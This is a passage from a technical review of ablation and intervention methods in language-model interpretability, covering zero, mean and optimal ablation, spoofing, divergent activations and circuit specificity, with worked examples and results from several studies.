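Attention heads can show the opposite pattern. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both ablations lowered performance on general tasks by about 1%, and zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6%. Keeping the heads' average output prevented little of the drop, so the model was probably relying on the part of their output that changes with the problem.

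Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use the same split of $a(x)$ to interpret ablations in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They give each head $h$ its own constant at each token position $t$:

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x).$$

They looked for heads that become important when a model learns to reason by comparing circuits from models before and after that training. They called the heads that appeared only afterwards reasoning heads. They then zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 of these heads in two models trained on the outputs of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the original model's circuits and heads from circuits for trivia questions. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved in AIME 2024 and AMC, two American mathematics competitions.

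| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original-model heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. The 7B model's score on the same competition rose after every ablation. Each ablation set a group to zero, a constant that carries no information about the input, so we can conclude more firmly that the model did not need information from any one of these groups to keep its score.

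The collapse of the 1.5B model without its trivia heads is harder to interpret. Zeroing massive activations has a similar effect, so these heads may supply a constant that the model needs for any task. They may equally carry information that every task requires. Mean ablation could help distinguish these possibilities, but Park and colleagues tried it only in a pilot with the other two groups.

In that pilot, they replaced five heads from each group with their averages at each position. Ablating either group lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues considered the method uninformative because it did not separate the groups, which they attributed to the difficulty of finding a suitable reference set. Maths prompts differ in length and content, and the same position may contain the setup of equations in one solution and an answer check in another. They therefore used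 zero ablation for the main results and treated a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

That reading of the zero ablations is careful, but it may understate how informative the pilot was. If the model relied equally on the varying part in both groups, a perfect test would also have produced two equal drops. Zero ablation can produce different drops in two groups merely because one has a larger or more important constant part.

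### How the reference set decides what counts as information

Because $\mu$ depends on the reference set, so does the split into $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Let $\mu_G$ be the average over general text and $\mu_T$ the average over prompts for one task. On a task prompt, the activation has three parts:

$$a(x) = \mu_G + (\mu_T - \mu_G) + \delta_T(x).$$

The first part is present in text of any kind. The second is shared by the task's prompts but absent from general text, and the third differs between task prompts. Mean ablation over task prompts removes only the third part. Mean ablation over general text removes the second and third, and zero ablation removes all three.

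Suppose a neuron averages 1 on general text and 6 on agreement prompts, where its activation is 6.5 after a singular noun and 5.5 after a plural one. On "The key" the activation is $6.5 = 1 + 5 + 0.5$. The 0.5 encodes grammatical number, and the 5 indicates that the noun phrase's verb is still to come. Replacing the activation with the task average, 6, removes only the number signal. Replacing it with the general average, 1, removes both signals. If performance drops only with the general average, the model probably uses the neuron to detect that a verb is still to come and gets the number from elsewhere.

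Which average to use depends on the question. A researcher who asks how the model chooses between "is" and "are" may want to leave the shared signal in place, while one who asks whether the neuron does anything for agreement should remove it. When a paper reports that a component is unnecessary, a reader who assumes the other question may misread the result. Wang and colleagues avoided the task's own average by using their three-name sentences. Li and Subramani made a similar choice when they checked their zero ablations of whole circuits by rerunning them with mean ablation, using averages from corrupted inputs for the task. Such averages keep the format of the task's prompts, which zero ablation removes.

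The experiments on syntactic agreement averaged over an even narrower set, the last tokens of grammatical sentences. If a unit's activation were high whenever a sentence was grammatical, this ablation would set it high for every sentence. The model could no longer use the unit to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it would still receive the signal that normally accompanies a grammatical sentence.

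The reference set seems to matter less for massive activations, because their values depend little on what the text is about. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of 32,000 produced massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, and the first token still developed massive activations. They traced the effect to one channel of the input to an early MLP block. When they gave that block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in this channel, but not if it was in either of two others. They found the same mechanism in all six models they examined. Average massive activations at the first token should therefore be similar for ordinary text and task prompts.

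### Necessary for one network

Even when no constant can replace a component without lowering performance, this shows only that the component is necessary in the trained network being studied. Other networks may do the same task without it. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 whose attention heads had their own adjustable biases. It performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations, presumably because it no longer had to use an ordinary token to produce a constant.

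Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same independence in larger models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying one design choice at a time. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1 with a largest activation of 3,818, while a version with a different arrangement of normalisation reached 10.0 with a largest activation of 92. Models such as LLaMA2-7B can't function when their massive activations are zeroed, but language modelling itself doesn't require such activations.

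How well an alternative network performs depends on the measure. Owen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with the extra biases and confirmed that its massive activations shrank, but the model did consistently worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the biases did not remove the massive activations at all. A claim that a network can do a task without some component therefore needs evidence from the task itself, not only from the training loss.

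A component whose ablation doesn't reduce performance may still be useful, because another part of the network can supply the same information.

Finally, even when ablation shows that a model needs the information in a component, it does not show what that information is. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make the model less likely to prefer "is" over "are" when "dog" is the subject, because the model has lost some of the information about which noun it read. The model may need the neuron on those sentences, but a researcher who lists it among the components for subject-verb agreement has learned little about how the model handles grammatical number. An attention head or an MLP block writes hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position, so a drop after its ablation leaves many more possibilities for which information the model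 was using.

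## How much of the damage comes from the replacement value?

If a researcher zeroes a head that carries grammatical number, later components no longer get information from that head about whether "key" is singular. But they still read the zero, and their response to it can do further damage. Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion, and the effect of misleading information in the new value spoofing. The ablation gap includes both, but only deletion shows how much the network relies on the component.

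### Deletion and spoofing

Spoofing can happen in two ways. In the first, the new value makes the network treat the input as a different one. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The key" but replaces one head's activation with its activation on "The keys". If the model relies on this head to tell singular from plural, it will give "are" a high probability, whereas a model that had lost the information would give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and always gives the right label a probability of one. Without the information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, but with the other input's activation it gives the right label a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite.

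In the second, the new value conflicts with what other components carry. Suppose two heads both carry grammatical number and always agreed during training. If the researcher changes only one, later layers receive "singular" from one head and "plural" from the other. The model was never trained on this combination, so its later activations may become incoherent, and it may predict neither the singular nor the plural verb.

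Spoofing is hard to avoid because an ordinary network has no value that means "no information". Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, can give zero that meaning because the network learns to work without the missing activations. Li and Janson point out that zero ablation would then accurately measure the effect of deleting a component. But retraining produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to study, and dropout tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes the new network harder to interpret.

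Researchers often describe the same problem as an intervention pushing the network out of distribution, into states it never reaches on real inputs. Li and Janson consider this description too coarse for internal components. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Some of these combinations are harmless because later components respond as they did before the replacement. A value that does occur naturally can also mislead, as the one from "The keys" does.

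### Optimal ablation

Every total ablation deletes all of a component's information about the input. If two total ablations of the same component give different gaps, the difference must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant with the smallest gap:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c L(c), \qquad L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, c),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

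Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs for the task, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than this one. The proof takes four steps:

1. A total ablation replaces the activation with a value $A$ that is independent of the input $X$. It may be random.
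2. Suppose $A$ happens to equal $c$. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, this reveals nothing about the input, so the inputs still follow $D$ and the expected loss is $L(c)$.
3. The loss of the whole procedure is the average of these losses over the possible values of $A$, or $\mathbb{E}_A[L(A)]$.
4. By definition, $L(c^*)$ is no larger than $L(c)$ for any $c$. It is therefore no larger than their average, and subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for the gaps.

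The second step fails for counterfactual patching because the replacement value depends on the input. Patching can therefore, in principle, do less damage than any constant value.

There is no general formula for $c^*$, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean activation on the task. For each batch of inputs, they run the intact and ablated models, calculate how a small change to each number in the constant would alter the loss, and move each number in the direction that lowers it. The network's weights stay fixed. For an attention head, they optimise the head's output before the output projection, so the constant can only write to parts of the residual stream that the head can reach. If the search stops short of the minimum, the measured optimal gap is too large and the estimate of spoofing is too small.

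The mean is the optimal replacement value when everything after the component is linear in its activation, the loss is squared distance, and the way later layers weight the activation doesn't vary with the activation. Language models don't meet these conditions, so the mean can be a poor choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs $h = 11$ for singular subjects and $h = 9$ for plural ones, and that the two occur equally often. The model's logit difference, which is the logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by that of "are", is

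$$d = 2(h - 10).$$

It is 2 for singular subjects and −2 for plural ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the logistic loss against the correct verb, $\log(1 + e^{-d})$ for singular subjects and $\log(1 + e^{d})$ for plural ones.

| Replacement | Value of $h$ | Mean loss | Gap | Share of gap from spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | 0.127 | 0 | – |
| Mean (also the optimum) | 10 | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0% |
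| Resample | 11 or 9 at random | 1.127 | 1.000 | 43% |
| Zero | 0 | 10.000 | 9.873 | 94% |

With the mean in place, $d$ is zero and the model gives both verbs the same probability. No prediction can do better without information about the subject's number, so the gap of 0.566 comes entirely from deleting that information. Resampling gives the right number half of the time, for a loss of 0.127, and the wrong one the other half, for a loss of 2.127. Zero ablation makes $d$ equal to −20 for every subject, so the model gives "are" about 485 million times the probability of "is". The loss is almost zero on plural subjects and about 20 on singular ones. The gap is about 9.87, and all of it beyond the 0.566 from deletion comes from using zero as the replacement value.

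Li and Janson's usual loss, which compares the ablated model with the intact one, would give gaps of 0.33, 0.76 and 9.63. The ranking is the same, and spoofing accounts for an even larger share of the zero-ablation gap. The example also shows that values the component really takes aren't always safer replacements. The component never outputs 10, yet replacing its output with 10 does the least damage. Resampling, which uses only real outputs, does almost twice as much.

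The mean is not optimal when singular and plural subjects are unequally common. If 90% are singular, the mean is 10.8 and gives a gap of 0.217. The optimal constant is about 11.1, which is higher than either of the component's natural values, and it gives a gap of 0.198. It carries no information about any particular subject, but it makes the model favour "is" to the right degree for this set of inputs.

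Even the optimal gap may include some spoofing. Suppose later layers set $d$ to 2 if $h$ is at least 10 and to −2 otherwise. Every constant then signals either "singular" or "plural", and none produces an uncertain prediction. The smallest possible gap is 1.000, but the lost information accounts for only 0.566 of it. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that normally convey strong, exact information. Subtracting the optimal gap from another total ablation's gap therefore gives a lower bound on that ablation's spoofing.

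### Single components in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested their method on indirect object identification, the task that uses the sentences about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks separately, using six methods. Their version of counterfactual patching took the activation from the same sentence with different random names.

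| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing made up at least 89% of the zero-ablation gap, 82% of the resampling gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap. Most of the damage that researchers would have attributed to losing the component came from the replacement value.

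The correlations suggest that spoofing inflates some components' gaps by a larger factor than others, which can change how the components rank. Zero ablation ranks them quite differently from counterfactual patching, while optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to patching's. Li and Janson regard patching as the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because its inputs share most of their words and conflicts between components are rarer. But agreement with patching doesn't prove that either ranking is correct.

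For the median component, the optimal gap is almost as large as the patching gap, but the average patching gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must therefore have patching gaps far above their optimal gaps. Patching can't delete more information than total ablation does, so the excess must come from spoofing, which matching the inputs reduces but doesn't eliminate.

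### Circuits

Spoofing could be worse when a researcher ablates many components at once, because more values can conflict. Li and Janson tested this by searching for circuits, ablating every connection outside each circuit and measuring the remaining gap. They divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and ran a separate search for each ablation method. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% lower than under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation had the lowest gap even though it used a single constant per component for all later token positions, while the other methods could use a different value at each one.

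Resampling seems to do worse here because it introduces conflicting information. The sentences about Mary and John follow several templates, so an activation from a random sentence may belong to a different word at almost every position. Li and Janson compared this with a task whose prompts all follow one template, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. In circuits of a few hundred connections, the loss under resampling was 6.7 times the loss under mean ablation on the names task, but only 1.7 times on the years task.

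The choice of ablation also affected how good the circuits found by human analysts appeared. On the names task, when Li and Janson used optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the analysts' had a gap only 29% lower. With the other methods, even circuits smaller than the analysts' had gaps 84–85% lower. Li and Janson think spoofing had made the analysts' work look worse than it was.

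Another possible explanation is that thousands of rounds of optimisation might find constants that make the circuit solve the task through mechanisms the intact model doesn't use for it. Li and Janson accept that this can happen, but they consider it unlikely for complex tasks because a network would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms. As a check, they optimised constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. The average loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by their search. They stopped the optimisation after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but longer runs in a smaller test helped the random circuits little. The check rules out constants that can make any circuit work, but it is less informative about a circuit that already contains most of the right parts and needs only a small change to work differently.

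### Locating facts

Optimal ablation also changed the results of causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. A researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original activations of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The corruption is usually random noise, but Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimised constant, in the larger model GPT-2 XL.

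Recovery differed more between layers with constants than with noise. At the last word, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with constants, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with constants. Li and Janson tuned each constant so that the restored layers would work as well as possible, which favours high recoveries, so the tuning can't explain the lower recoveries in the middle layers.

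### Later use

Researchers have cited optimal ablation more often than they have adopted it as their standard method. Mueller and colleagues include it as a baseline in their *MIB* benchmark, but base all the benchmark's evaluations on counterfactual inputs. They cite the argument that such inputs give components only values they would really take. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value for the model and mention optimal ablation as an alternative, but don't use it to check their results.

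*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into parts and trains a score for how much each part matters on each input. If a part's score is zero, the model's output should stay about the same however much of that part is removed. Checking every combination of removals would take too many runs, so the training uses random amounts of removal along with amounts chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage. The model must therefore withstand the worst replacement the method allows, whereas optimal ablation requires only that at least one replacement be harmless. A part could pass optimal ablation's test and fail this one, and researchers disagree about which kind of replacement is right.

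### Activations outside the natural distribution

Interventions other than ablation can also put a network into unnatural states. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mainly in input-specific interventions. The paper defines an activation as divergent if it lies outside the set of activations the network produces on real inputs.

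Their geometric argument shows how mixing two natural activations can produce a divergent one. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, and that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the circle. A researcher patches the first number from the first input into a run on the second. The result is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

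$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

about 41% beyond the edge. Each number is natural by itself, but the pair is not. Grant and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In a box, the range of each number doesn't depend on the others, and neurons in a real network are rarely so independent.

The argument shows only that some patches must diverge. Replacing the entire activation avoids the problem at that point in the network, because the result is the other input's natural activation. Mean ablation of one number also keeps the activation inside this particular circle, because it moves the activation towards the centre line. If the natural activations instead formed a ring or two separate clusters, mean ablation could move the activation into an empty region.

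Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations. The second replaces an activation with a reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable and swaps only those between inputs. The researchers measured how far the altered activations would have to move to match a natural set. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural sets. Grant and colleagues did not measure zero or mean ablation, so their results don't show which family of interventions diverges most.

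### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers don't respond to it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and the layer's output is unchanged. The same can hold for a whole series of layers. If everything downstream depends only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 never naturally occurs alongside the other values.

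Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Two of the units each respond to one of the two types of A input, and the third is inactive on every natural input.

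Grant and colleagues tried to turn two B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes. Both interventions appeared to succeed. The patch activated the first unit on one input, as a natural A input can, but on the other it activated only the third unit, with a value of 0.5. Someone who saw only the network's answers would conclude that the patch had engaged its usual way of recognising A. When they moved the second altered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the network no longer classified it as A.

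A divergent activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network still classifies the patched input as A when a context signal is low, but classifies it as a third class, C, once the signal passes 0.75. Without the patch, no signal below 1 produces C. An experiment that used only low signals would miss this change.

A divergence that activates a hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works. In an ablation study, an unnatural value may disrupt later layers and make an unneeded component look necessary. It may also activate a substitute mechanism, which hides the model's normal reliance on the ablated component.

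### Reducing and detecting divergence

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise divergence while training the intervention. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations from inputs that have the intended properties, such as a singular subject in the past tense. With $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ for this average, the penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

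The penalty is lowest when the patched activation is close to the average and points in the same direction. Grant and colleagues added it to the training of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. A small weight on the penalty reduced divergence, and the interventions produced the intended answers as often as before. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a modified penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training. The interventions also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

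The remedy reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The modified version was tested only on simple artificial data. The remedy also requires labels for the properties that the patched activation should have and a trainable intervention for the penalty to act on, and zero and mean ablation have neither.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to detect harmful cases after patching. It flags patched activations that lie far from the natural ones, then classifies them as harmless if their effect on the score is small and pernicious if it is large. Nadaf describes this as a partial mitigation. One weakness is that patching a component that matters should also have a large effect, so a large effect alone doesn't show that the replacement was pernicious.

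*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses distance more cautiously. It compares interventions at the token position of interest in Gemma 3 with the same interventions one position later. Both sets of interventions moved the activations about equally far from their natural values, but their effects on the model's stated confidence were very different, so distance alone can't explain the effects. The comparison doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that responds to the first position but not the second.

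In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify harmful cases at all. They added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so normal behaviour didn't change, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. Of 1.4 million interventions, mostly variants of patching and DAS, they took those that had produced the intended answer and checked which had done so through a planted pathway.

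On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying interventions that relied on planted pathways. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Liu and Chen got better results by holding later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was unnatural.

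Liu and Chen's results also bear on the worry about optimised constants. When they trained DAS on the he-or-she task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways, so optimisation finds such shortcuts if they exist. They didn't test optimal ablation, which has less freedom than DAS because its constant can activate a hidden pathway but can't carry information about which answer the current input requires.

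Experiments with planted pathways don't show how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement when Liu and Chen intervened at the last token and barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. They chose this setup to provoke false successes, so the figure is probably lower in ordinary experiments. But the test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its natural range, so even the GPT-2 and Pythia figures may be underestimates.

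## Why do these interventions affect unrelated behaviour?

Even an ideal replacement value, which would delete a component's information without misleading the rest of the network, would also delete information unrelated to the researcher's question. Every later component would lose that information at once. For example, an attention head that carries grammatical number may also carry the topic of the sentence, so ablating it to study verb agreement could make the model worse at tasks that don't involve verbs.

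### Several kinds of information in one component

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Makelov and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. An attention head compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with vectors from earlier positions to determine how much information to take from each. In one of the heads that copy the answer, the query represented the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two came first. Overwriting the query with a constant removes all three pieces of information.

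The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition: a network seems to represent more features than it has dimensions, a feature being a meaningful property such as "plural". The activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$a \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is the feature's strength on the current input, and the number of features $m$ exceeds the number of neurons. So many directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Some neurons must therefore take part in several features.

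In a small invented example, two neurons represent three features with evenly spaced directions. The directions are $u_1 = (1, 0)$ for plural nouns, $u_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ for animals and $u_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$ for the past tense. Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If only the animal feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activation is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and the reading for "animal" is 1. If a researcher zeroes the first neuron to remove grammatical number, the activation becomes $(0, 0.87)$ and the reading for "animal" falls to about 0.75. The ablation weakens the animal signal even though the plural feature wasn't active on this input. Mean ablation would also change this signal, unless the neuron's average was −0.5.

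### Information that many tasks need

Smaller units might separate features that share a neuron, but they can't prevent side effects when several behaviours rely on the same information. The "dog" neuron that Mueller and colleagues describe could be an example. After reading "The dog", a model can use this neuron to choose the verb, choose a later pronoun or predict that the animal will bark. Ablating the neuron may affect all three, even if it detects only "dog".

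The same neuron shows how ablation can add irrelevant components to a list. Suppose a researcher tests agreement with 20 nouns in ten sentences each, and ablating the neuron lowers $p(\text{is}) - p(\text{are})$ by 0.30 in the "dog" sentences but doesn't change it in the others. The average effect is 0.015, which most researchers would ignore. If the test had only five nouns, including "dog", the average for the same model would be 0.06, and the neuron might make the list. Reporting the effect for each noun separately would expose the problem. A minimal pair might not, because swapping "dog" for "dogs" also changes the activation of a neuron that responds to the first word but not the second.

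Nearly every task relies on some of the same components. Li and Subramani built circuits for six different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components in all six: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads put 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text, as heads often do by default. Another put 74% on the body of the prompt, and much of that went to the digits in a sum, the truth values in a logical expression, or the names in sentences about two people, depending on the task. Ablating this head would harm both arithmetic and name-copying, so calling it an arithmetic head or a name head would be misleading. Li and Subramani looked at only 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the MLP blocks, so the roles of most of the shared components remain unknown.

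### Rescaling by normalisation

Ablation can also disturb information that the ablated component never carried. The cause is the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP block. In a common version called RMSNorm, the $i$-th number in the stream, $x_i$, becomes

$$\frac{\gamma_i x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squares of all the numbers at that position, $\gamma_i$ is a learned weight, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on everything in the stream. Removing one component's output therefore changes the scale of all the others.

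Suppose a component's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and accounts for 36% of its squared length. Zeroing it leaves 64%, so the stream shrinks to 0.8 of its length, and normalisation then makes everything that remains 1.25 times as large as before. If this happens just before the model computes its output, a model that gave "is" six times the probability of "are" will now give "is" about 9.4 times the probability of "are" ($6^{1.25}$), even if the component favoured neither verb. A researcher who measures probabilities would find an effect on agreement and might conclude that the component carries grammatical number.

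Rescaling at the end of the network doesn't change which token is most likely, so it wouldn't affect accuracy. In earlier layers, the rescaled values pass through nonlinear attention and MLP blocks, which can change the answer. Mean ablation avoids most of the rescaling if the component's output is nearly constant, because the average then has almost the same length as the output it replaces. It helps less if the output varies a lot between inputs.

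### Measuring damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani directly tested whether ablating a circuit mainly harms the task it belongs to. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, both in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3-4B.

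To build the circuits, they scored every component on 1,000 examples per task. Each example $x$ had a corrupted partner $x'$ with a different answer, such as a sum with other numbers or a question with its options in another order. One scoring method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates what would happen if component $c$ took its activation from the partner:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}.$$

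The first factor is the difference between the component's activations on the two inputs. The second is the sensitivity of $L$, the log-probability of the right answer, to that activation. EAP-IG averages this sensitivity over $m = 5$ points along the line from $z'$, the numerical encoding of the corrupted input, to $z$, that of the original. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), uses a similar product but computes the sensitivity differently, partly by treating the normalisation scale as fixed. RelP therefore ignores any effect a component has by rescaling the stream, although zeroing the component still causes that rescaling.

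Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed these components and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

Removing that many components would probably do some harm whichever ones the researchers chose. As a control, they also zeroed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the control set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. Removing the control set can also lower accuracy substantially. In one version of OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and blocks, removing a large circuit for the colour questions lowered accuracy from between 93% and 98% to about 29%, while removing a matched random set lowered it to between 38% and 63%.

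The control doesn't show whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others. For that, Li and Subramani defined the specificity gap. Let $d(A, B)$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The gap for task $A$ is the drop caused by its own circuit minus the average drop caused by the other five:

$$d(A, A) - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} d(A, B).$$

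If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 55 points, the gap is 5 points. The table averages the results over all tasks and models.

| Units and scoring method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
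| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

In the first row, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did far more harm than removing the random control, but it did almost no more harm to the circuit's own task than to the others. Both comparisons are needed because the first alone could make generally important components look like the mechanism behind one task. The RelP circuits were a little more specific on average, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points under zero ablation. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

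### Overlapping circuits or blunt removal?

Li and Subramani found their circuits with contrast pairs and then removed them with an input-independent ablation, so a gap near zero has at least two possible explanations. The circuits may share most of their components, so that ablating one is nearly the same as ablating another. Or their components may have different roles, but zeroing them may destroy so much else that performance drops on every task.

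The circuits overlap heavily. Li and Subramani measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, the index averaged 0.56 between tasks, whereas two random tenths of a model would score about 0.05. In the Gemma models it was never below 0.62, and the circuits for logical expressions and for names were sometimes identical. When they are identical, ablating either one has the same effect, so the gap between them is zero however precise the ablation is. But the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 0.23, so the components in a circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task.

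Earlier studies had interpreted overlap between two tasks' circuits as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. According to Li and Subramani, one study found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for names were also in its circuit for coloured objects. The new results make that interpretation less convincing, because the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, and those tasks don't seem to share much of an algorithm.

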